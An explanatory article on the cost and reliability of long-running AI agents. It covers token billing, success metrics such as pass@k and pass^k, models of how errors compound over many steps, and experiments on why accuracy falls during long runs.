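# Why long-running AI agents are costly and unreliable, and what limits their use on professional work

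## How an agent works in a loop, and how its work is billed and scored

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result. Language models, which also run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text. A chatbot usually answers and stops, but an agent can search a folder, open a file, run some code or fill in a form on a website, then read what came back and continue, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Companies offer agents that write software, do research, deal with customers and operate desktop programs. Each additional round costs money and gives the agent another chance to make a mistake.

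### One job in forty steps

Suppose the owner of a small manufacturer asks an agent to reconcile the company's supplier invoices for October, which are thirty PDF files in a folder. The agent has to check that each invoice appears in the ledger at the right amount and that the bank statement shows a matching payment, then write up anything that does not match.

Ordinary software called the scaffold (some companies call it a harness) first assembles a text containing general instructions, a description of the available tools (list a folder, read a file, search the ledger, write a spreadsheet) and finally the owner's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an invoice agent would work in the same way. The scaffold sends the text to the model, which returns either a request to use a tool or a final message. Here it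 returns a request to list the files in the folder. The model cannot open the folder itself, so the scaffold carries out the request. The scaffold then adds the thirty file names to the end of the text and sends the whole text to the model again.

A step is one model call and the tool use that follows it. In steps 2 and 3 of the invoice job, the agent fetches the ledger and the bank statement. At step 4 the model requests the first invoice. At step 5 it writes that the first invoice matches and requests the second, and so on until the thirtieth invoice arrives at step 33. A few discrepancies remain, such as an invoice that the firm seems to have entered twice and a payment that is $90 short. In steps 34 to 38, the agent searches the ledger for the duplicate and finds the credit note that explains the $90. At step 39 it writes the spreadsheet. The loop ends at step 40, when the model writes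 a message to the owner without requesting a tool. A run is the complete attempt, from the instruction to that last message.

Forty steps is a modest number. Bolin notes that Codex could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

### No memory between calls

The model retains nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the connection is "stateless", so the developer's software must send the full history every time. At step 20 of the invoice job, the model's only record of step 19 is the text in that history. If the model misread an amount at step 9, the wrong figure stays in the history for steps 10 to 40 unless something prompts a correction.

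OpenAI and Anthropic also offer to keep the history on their own servers, in Anthropic's case as a trial feature, so that the scaffold sends only new text. This reduces the amount of data sent but saves little else, because the model still has to work from the earlier text. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, OpenAI bills all the earlier text in the chain as input, just as if the scaffold had sent it again.

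Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives typical sizes of about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and about 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form. The count also depends on the model. Anthropic's newer models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than its older ones did, so two models' prices per token may not be directly comparable.

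The context is all the text the model can read at a step. Its maximum size is called the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* gives as one million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for some older ones. The general instructions, the tool descriptions, the whole history with every tool result, and the model's reply all count towards the limit.

Suppose, using invented but plausible sizes, that the context in the invoice job holds 20,000 tokens at step 4, most of them from the ledger and the bank statement. Each later step adds 2,500 tokens, 2,000 from an invoice and 500 from the model's own writing. The context then holds 60,000 tokens at step 20 and 110,000 at step 40, which fits easily. A run of several hundred steps may not fit, so scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes some threshold. Codex does this automatically.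 The risk is that the shorter version leaves out something that matters later, such as a supplier's account number that looked unimportant at step 12.

### What appears on the bill

A provider that charges by use sorts the tokens of each call into kinds and charges a different rate for each.

New input is text that the provider has not processed before, which in the invoice job is mainly the latest invoice. Cached input is text from earlier calls whose processing the provider has stored and can reuse. Output is what the model writes, including the reasoning that many current models write before they act. Anthropic bills that reasoning as output and, on models that keep it in the history, bills it again as input at later steps.

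Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that output tokens cost the most because the model has to generate them one at a time. Input is all available at the start, so the chips can process many tokens at once. Cached input is cheapest because the provider has already done most of the computation.

The price lists of late 2026 show wide gaps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output rates for the model of that name as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its flagship models. The table shows these rates and those of two cheaper Anthropic models in US dollars per million tokens.

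| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (up to 100,000 tokens of input) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Output costs five times as much as new input in every row. The price of cached input ranges from a tenth of the price of new input down to a fortieth. All of Haiku 5.5's rates rise fivefold once the input to a call exceeds 100,000 tokens. With the sizes assumed above, the invoice job would pass that threshold at step 37.

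At step 20 of the invoice job, the scaffold sends 60,000 tokens, of which 57,500 were already in the context at step 19. At the GPT-6.2 Astra rates, those 57,500 tokens cost 2.3 cents as cached input. The 2,500 new tokens cost 2.5 cents, because OpenAI charges $10 per million instead of $8 for new input that it also stores for reuse. The model writes 500 tokens, which cost 2 cents, bringing the step to 6.8 cents. Without caching, all 60,000 tokens would count as new input and the step would cost 50 cents. With or without caching, the old text is billed again at every later step, so the cost of a run can grow faster than its number of steps.

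The discount applies only when the provider can reuse its earlier work, which requires the new text to begin with exactly the same tokens as the old one. Scaffolds therefore add to the end of the history and avoid changing the beginning. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order from one call to the next. Because the tool descriptions are near the top of the text, the stored work was lost. Stored work also expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes or, at a higher initial charge, for an hour, and each reuse renews the period. If an invoice agent waits over lunch for the owner's answer, its history may therefore be billed at the full input price when the agent resumes.

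Tools and hosting can add separate charges. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches, plus the cost of the tokens in the results, and $0.08 an hour to run an agent on its servers. For the invoice job, which searches only the firm's own files, tokens would make up nearly the whole bill.

Many people never see such a bill because they pay a fixed subscription fee, which lets them use the model up to some limit. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 both by subscription and by the token. According to the vendor Yotta Labs (2026), several OpenAI plans included GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at no extra charge but with a weekly or monthly cap on messages. Some large OpenAI customers have agreements to pay by the token even for ordinary chat use.

 

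Subscriptions suit chat better than they suit agents. Bai and colleagues point out that a typical chat user consumes a fairly predictable number of tokens, so a provider can set a flat fee and make a profit, but an agent can use a great many tokens even on a simple task. Customers who pay by use bear that uncertainty themselves. They learn the price of a run only when it is over, and they owe the money even if it fails. A subscriber whose run fails loses part of an allowance instead. Prices per token are more useful for comparing an agent's cost with a person's wage, since a flat fee does not show what any one job cost.

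### Scoring an agent that varies from run to run

A checker, which may be a set of software tests, another model or a person, decides whether a run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, the checker for the invoice job should open the spreadsheet and not rely on the agent's closing message. Checking the spreadsheet is easy if an accountant has already prepared a correct version. Otherwise, a person may have to redo much of the job to check it.

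The score also depends on how strict the checker is. Suppose the agent handles 29 of the 30 invoices correctly. The run fails under a pass-or-fail rule that requires a complete reconciliation, but scores 97% under a rule that gives credit for each invoice.

The same agent with the same instruction may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday, because there is an element of chance in how a model produces text. Testers therefore run each task several times. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, makes six runs per task. The results then allow at least three different scores:

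- The success rate on one attempt, which is what most people mean when they quote a percentage.
- The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, usually written pass@k.
- The chance that all k attempts succeed, usually written pass^k.

If an agent makes k independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all succeed is p^k. With a 70% success rate and four attempts, the agent has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.3^4) and about a 24% chance of succeeding every time (0.7^4). With ten attempts, these chances are nearly 100% and about 3%.

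The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or unfit for use, and which score is relevant depends on the job. The 99% is useful to a programmer who has good tests, because the tests will identify the attempt that worked. It is much less useful to the manufacturer, who would have four reconciliations and no quick way to tell which one is right. The manufacturer wants an agent that gets the job right every month from October to January, and the 24% comes closer to measuring that. Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, makes the same point about customer support, where an agent that fails every third request is not ready for use.

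The 99% and 24% figures assume independent attempts at a single task, each with a 70% chance of success. They cannot be inferred from an average success rate over many tasks. Suppose an agent always solves seven of ten tasks and never solves the other three. Its average success rate is 70% whether the measure is success on one attempt, at least one success in four, or success on all four. Even on a single task, attempts may share a cause of failure, such as a faded scan that the model misreads in every run.

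### Three meanings of "long"

People call an agent's task long in three senses, and the three can come apart.

The first is how long the agent runs by the clock. At half a minute per step, the invoice job takes twenty minutes. The time depends on the speed of the provider's machines and how long the tools take, so a slow bank website could double it without changing the work.

The number of steps, by contrast, determines how often the model has to act correctly and how often the history goes back to it. An agent could read the thirty invoices five at a time instead of one by one, as above, which would cut 24 steps without making the job any smaller. It could also hand the invoices to thirty helper agents working in parallel, which would reduce the clock time but might well increase the total number of steps.

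Another measure is the time the task would take a person. A bookkeeper might need four hours for the October invoices, and that figure stays the same however the agent does the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses human working time to measure how hard a task is. A time horizon of two hours means that METR predicts the model will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the agent runs for two hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions.

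Human time is also ambiguous, because it depends on who does the work and what counts as one task. METR means the time needed by a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer. The firm's regular bookkeeper, who knows the suppliers, might finish in half that time. METR also does not count many separate small tasks as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The invoice job has elements of both. The firm could split the work of checking invoices against the ledger among several people, because each check has little to do with the next, but finding an invoice that somebody entered twice requires looking at the entries together.

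## Mathematical models of how errors add up over many steps

The simplest model assumes that a run succeeds only if every step is correct. It gives each step the same probability p of being correct, called the step accuracy, and assumes that an error at one step does not affect the next. The chance of completing n steps without an error is then p^n, the same formula as pass^k but with steps in place of whole runs. At a step accuracy of 99%, the forty-step invoice job would succeed about 67% of the time, and a 400-step job less than 2% of the time.

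Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta and New York University, used the formula to argue against language models in general. He presented the argument in March 2023 at NYU's debate in New York, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, and again at Harvard a year later. The Harvard slides, LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), define e as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still made the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

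Counting errors per token instead of per step makes the required accuracy much higher. The invoice agent writes about 20,000 tokens in forty steps. If a single wrong token were fatal, the agent would have to get fewer than one token in 29,000 wrong to succeed half the time. But few tokens are that critical, since a model can word a remark badly or start a calculation wrongly and then redo it. A step is a more natural unit for agents because each one usually ends with a tool result that the model can check against its prediction.

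### The longest run at a given success rate

The same formula gives the longest run that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. Then n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps (0.693 divided by 0.01005). At 99.9% accuracy per step, the task length rises to about 693 steps.

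| Step accuracy | Success over 40 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 67% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Even a low error rate per step can make an agent fail often on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail half of its 69-step runs. To do the manufacturer's invoice job correctly in 99 months out of 100, the agent could make only one error in about 4,000 steps.

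Small gains in accuracy also greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. When per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests made up of short questions hide this effect. If a model improves from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, its gains appear to be shrinking, but the length of task it can complete doubles each time.

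A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum reply to LeCun, called halving the error rate an outstanding feat that "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. That is discouraging if error rates halve once a decade, but encouraging if they halve twice a year. The formula gives the shape of the decline, but the number of steps before errors become a serious problem depends on the error rate p, and LeCun's argument sets no lower limit on p.

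### Errors that cluster and errors that get repaired

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes step accuracy stays constant, errors are independent, and the model never corrects itself. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether those assumptions hold in real systems guided by a checker.

When errors are not independent, the success rate can be higher or lower than p^n. At 99% accuracy, 100 runs of forty steps contain about 40 errors. If the errors are scattered at random, they spoil about 33 runs. If they come in bursts of five, they spoil at most eight, so p^n underestimates the success rate. Falling accuracy lowers the success rate. An agent that is 99% accurate for twenty steps and 95% accurate for the next twenty completes the job only 29% of the time. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy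 does fall during a run, partly because a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones, which is called self-conditioning.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with results from ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B, an open model, completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to errors that persist from step to step. That explanation is doubtful, because such errors would cluster in the same runs and leave more of the other runs free of errors, which would raise the success rate. The shortfall suggests instead that each part of a long task went worse than it would have alone, or that the long tasks had harder parts. Averaged across all ten models, however, the success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long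 ones, which is higher than the 34% the formula predicts.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats the assumption that steps fail independently as "a useful null model", not an established law. It reports that outcomes tend towards two extremes. In a simulated vending business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which its performance collapsed and rarely recovered. Average accuracy per step doesn't describe either the profitable runs or the collapsed ones well.

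Recovery affects reliability over long runs more than clustering does. If an agent errs at 1% of its steps but repairs nine in ten errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate is 0.1%. In general, an error rate e with a repaired share r gives an effective rate of e × (1 − r). In this example, repairs raise the run length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success from 69 steps to 693. Repairs also add few steps, because a forty-step run at a 1% error rate contains only 0.4 errors on average. Even at five extra steps per repair, the run would be only about two steps longer on average.

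In the discussion under *Contra LeCun*, another commenter's main objection to the "doomed" argument was that models can recover from errors. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, detect the mistake and end with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Errors therefore don't have to accumulate, but how much this helps depends on how often agents recover.

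*ReflectPO* (2026) found a correction rate far below nine in ten. It examined Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tests of multi-turn tool use, with a stronger model judging each step. At least one error appeared in 79% of runs on one test and 96% on the other, and the model later corrected about 19% of its erroneous steps. If an agent corrects 19% of its errors, a 1% error rate per step acts like 0.81%, and the run length with a 50% chance of success rises only from 69 steps to about 85. Larger models may well do better, so the 19% figure should not be assumed to hold for the best agents of late 2026.

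Agents often have the information they need to recover from an error but do not act on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to read the full records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, information contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it leaves out errors that agents repaired successfully and cannot be used to estimate r. The results do suggest that r could be a good deal higher even if single steps were no more accurate.

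### A half-life measured in human time

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding model to METR's data, measuring task length by the time a person would need instead of by the number of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If this rate stays constant throughout a task, the chance of success declines exponentially with task length, as radioactive material decays over time.

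Each agent then has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. If T is that horizon in minutes, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is 0.5^(t/T). Doubling the task's length squares the success probability. An agent with a half-life of four hours would complete the bookkeeper's four-hour October reconciliation half the time, and both October and November a quarter of the time. This also explains why an agent that can do one day's work cannot produce two days' work simply by repeating the process.

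The formula already derived gives the horizon for any success rate s as the half-life times ln(s)/ln(0.5). That multiplier is about 1/3 for 80%, 1/7 for 90% and 1/70 for 99%, so the agent with a four-hour half-life could work at 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person up to about three and a half minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the rate METR had measured at the time, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

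The evidence for the model was informal. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, close to the predicted third. People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would imply about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, and that the graph might also be mixing people of different ability.

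### Signs that the hazard falls

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard generalization of an exponential. Its formula is exp(−(t/c)^κ), where c sets the time scale and the shape κ controls how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises during the task if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models. Ord was persuaded because κ was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin.

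With a shape of 0.6, the hazard four hours into a task would be 57% of what it was after one hour. The table shows how much this changes the predictions for an agent with a given 50% horizon.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 90% horizon | 1/7 | 1/23 |
| 99% horizon | 1/70 | 1/1,160 |
| Success on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% |
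| Success on a task four times as long | 6% | 20% |

For a given half-life, a falling hazard raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks but shortens the tasks an agent can complete with high reliability. The 99% horizon of the agent with a four-hour half-life shrinks from three and a half minutes to about twelve seconds. Ord warned against trusting such figures and called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain", because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon twenty times higher.

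Records of individual failures are only weak evidence of a falling hazard. Wang and colleagues found that half of the faults in the 95 failed runs occurred within the first 18% of the run, compared with the first 42% expected under a constant hazard and a 50% success rate. But the study recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure, which favours early steps. It also pooled tasks of very different difficulty, which alone can make a constant hazard appear to fall.

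### Easy and hard tasks in the same curve

A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks can make an agent's hazard appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard, and the agent has a 5% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. It completes 95% of easy one-hour tasks and 50% of hard ones, an average of 72.5%. The averages for two, three and four hours are 58%, 49% and 44%. With each added hour, the success rate drops by 21%, then 15%, then 11% of its previous value. The drops shrink because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes, and by four hours they account for nearly all of them.

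Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, proved that any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same is true of METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. In a simulation with constant hazards and enough variety in difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had seemed to show a falling hazard.

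The hazard within each task could even be rising. Zhao assumes that tasks differ by a difficulty factor Z, so that the chance of success on a given task is exp(−Z × (t/c)^w), where w is the shape within that task. With a suitable spread of difficulties, a pooled shape of 0.6 is compatible with any w of 0.6 or more, including 1 (a constant hazard) and 2 (a rising one). The pooled curve therefore gives only a lower limit for w. More runs on more tasks would measure the curve better but wouldn't remove this ambiguity, so Hamilton's fits cannot establish the conclusion Ord drew from them.

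### What a second run of the same task reveals

METR's repeated runs of each task contain information that the pooled curve leaves out. If one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z × (t/c)^w), two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z × (t/c)^w). This equals exp(−Z × (2^(1/w) × t/c)^w), the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/w) times as long. The relation also holds for averages over tasks if the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

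With a constant hazard, w is 1 and the factor is 2, so succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. In the example above, the chance of two successes at one hour is the average of 0.95² and 0.5², or 58%, which matches the two-hour success rate. The factor is 1.4 for a rising hazard with w equal to 2, and 3.2 for a falling hazard with w equal to 0.6. We can therefore find w by comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two.

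This result still depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. In the invoice job, this means the agent is as accurate on the first ten invoices in a folder of thirty as it is in a folder of ten. If the larger folder makes even the first ten harder, success will fall steeply with length even if the hazard never rises during a run.

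Results recorded only at the end of a task normally cannot reveal such a failure. If lengthening any task would lower its chance of success, all the results lie on a single declining curve, and a model in which short tasks are simply the beginnings of long ones fits them perfectly. Zhao proves that no statistical method applied to those results alone can then distinguish that model from one in which length makes the early steps harder. Researchers can distinguish them by recording whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint and, ideally, running the same task at two lengths.

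### Four experiments on the same steps in longer tasks

Zhao ran four such experiments, fixing the tests and freezing the code before seeing the results of each. The task was a chain of small calculations. The model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers, and at each step it had to multiply the previous result by a number from one list and add a number from the other. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, so the first 24 answers were the same. Each step was a line in a single reply rather than a round of tool use. Each experiment used 100 new chains and ran each chain eight times at each length.

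| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Accuracy lost on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, pilot's settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

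In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption, that accuracy on the early steps does not depend on the task's total length, failed in all four experiments and for both models. Qwen3-8B, at its recommended settings, was equally accurate over the first six steps at both lengths, but its failure rate on steps 19 to 24 rose from 1.8% when the task ended there to 13.4% when it continued.

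Longer lists explained most of the drop in Qwen3-8B, though they added just 144 tokens to the input. Most of the drop remained when Zhao gave the model the 48-number lists but asked for only the first 24 results. Asking for more results from lists of the same length had little effect. In gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more results accounted for much of the rest. The experiments do not show whether the models had trouble finding the right number in a longer list or lost track during longer reasoning.

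A separate check that does not depend on the prefix assumption compared the two halves of the same long runs. If the hazard did not rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was about 50 percentage points below that minimum, and it was also below the minimum in the other experiments. The risk was therefore greater in the second half for at least some of the chains. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate returned to the level of a short task.

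These experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but they covered only two small open models and one artificial task, so they do not establish that it fails in professional work. Agents may have the same problem. *Beyond pass@1* reports that runs by GLM-4.5 Air, another open model, ended before completing even the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. But the short and long tasks were different, and the long ones may have been harder at the start.

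### METR's runs reconsidered

Zhao then applied the two-run comparison to METR's public records. An older release covers 170 tasks and had enough data for 33 models, while a newer one covers 228 tasks and had enough data for 20. No model showed a statistically clear fall in the hazard during a task in any of the main analyses. Zhao describes this as a failure to find evidence of a fall, which is weaker than evidence that the hazard does not fall.

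By contrast, Zhao's estimates for the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, leaned toward a rising hazard. All five such models in the older release showed a clear rise, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times, which reduces the risk that two runs failed for a shared technical reason. In the newer release, Zhao could make this stricter comparison for five of the ten strongest models, and three of those five showed a clear rise. The result also depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer release that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten models showed a clear rise.

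Even the clear cases have two possible explanations. The agent may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because early errors cause later ones. Or tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the start, perhaps because they come with longer instructions and more files. METR's records are consistent with both explanations. They also only cover models up to the generation of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, not the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

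Nobody yet knows whether an agent on a real task becomes more or less likely to fail as it proceeds. This hardly matters for predicting success near the measured 50% horizon, where the competing models give nearly the same results. It matters a great deal to the manufacturer, who needs the reconciliation to be right every month and would have to rely on estimates of the 99% horizon, which differ by a factor of ten or more.

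The shape of the hazard also affects whether splitting a job helps. Suppose the agent completes the whole invoice job 25% of the time, and the firm divides the job into two halves. A bookkeeper confirms the result of the first half, and the agent starts the second afresh from there. With a constant hazard, the chance that both halves succeed is still 25%. With a rising hazard of shape 2 it is 50%, because the agent never reaches the riskier late stretch. With a falling hazard of shape 0.6 it is 16%, because the agent goes through the risky opening twice. These figures leave out retries of a failed half and the cost of the bookkeeper's check.

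Benchmarks that already repeat their runs could settle much of this with little extra work. Zhao proposes that they also record whether each run is still correct at one or more preset checkpoints, and include tasks of different lengths that start the same way.

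## Controlled experiments on why accuracy falls during long runs

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in more than length, which makes it hard to say why agents fail at them. Several research groups have therefore built artificial tasks, such as Zhao's chains of small calculations, in which they can change the number of steps or the contents of the history and keep everything else the same. Much of this work builds on experiments that Sinha and colleagues published in 2025.

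### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). To test execution alone, they gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it received one word and had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total.

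The main comparison covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models had to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, and larger models completed more turns correctly. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its step accuracy had been constant, it could have been no higher than about 95.5%, which is well below the model's accuracy on the first turn.

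Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore could not have come from early errors carried forward in the total.

### Planting errors in the history

By turn 100, the context is longer than it was at the start and contains the model's own mistakes, and either could lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and chose what share of them would be wrong. If all the invented answers are correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, with the length unchanged, the extra drop comes from the mistakes in the context, an effect called self-conditioning.

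Both effects appeared, but larger models overcame only the first. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the researchers planted more errors in it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

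Thinking, meaning the reasoning that a model has been trained to write before it answers, removed the self-conditioning effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong as when all were correct. The training may have made them aim for a correct answer instead of a likely one. They also worked out each turn afresh, because the software deleted the thinking from previous turns, and their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Prompting a model to check its answers did not fully remove the effect.

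A separate test supplied all the words at once and measured the longest list whose numbers a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. GPT-5 with thinking reached 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are weak evidence about agents working in a loop, because the model could see the whole list from the start and add the numbers in any order.

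### How far thinking protects newer models

Reasoning models can ignore old answers to other sums, but a failed attempt at the same problem is more likely to mislead them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check each solution before writing their own. On the mathematics problems, the accuracy of most of the open models fell by around 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on ten problems from a 2024 competition. Labelling the wrong solution as wrong did not restore the lost accuracy in most models.

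The strongest models lost much less. One wrong solution lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point on those ten problems and by six points on a set from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro lost no points on the ten problems and four on the 2025 set. An agent that retries a failed step is in a similar position to these models, because the failed attempt is still in its context.

Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, found no sign that errors became more frequent during a guessing game played by six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One copy of the model saw up to 1,024 paragraphs and had to identify a secretly chosen one by asking yes-or-no questions of a second copy, which saw only that paragraph. With 1,024 paragraphs the game took ten questions, because each answer can at best halve the candidates. The combined results of the five best models fitted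 a constant reliability of 92.8% per round, which implies winning about 47% of ten-round games. Failing one round did not make failing the next more likely. However, ten rounds is a short run, and the questioner could not see which answers were wrong, so this was a weak test of self-conditioning.

A record of earlier failures can even help an agent. In *LEAF* (2026), agents controlled robots and could try again after failing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 45% of first attempts. Retries raised this to 62% when the agent remembered nothing from earlier attempts, and to 86% when it kept the history. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figures were 44%, 58% and 79%. The main difficulty in these tasks was working out the hidden cause of a failure, and the history contained evidence about it, unlike the wrong sums in the 2025 experiment.

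### Information that goes missing

A model can also make an error because it no longer has the information it needs for a step. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, tested this on four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. They first confirmed that the models could do each step when given all the necessary information. Then the scaffold cleared the context at every step and showed the models only the latest few results, although they might need older ones for later steps. When the result required for a step was missing, the models answered correctly 11% of the time. Restoring that result raised accuracy to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length instead gave 0%.

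Missing information also caused errors in later steps. In one run of 64 sums, the model made 19 errors because an input was missing and 26 because it added up results that were already wrong. It made no arithmetic mistakes.

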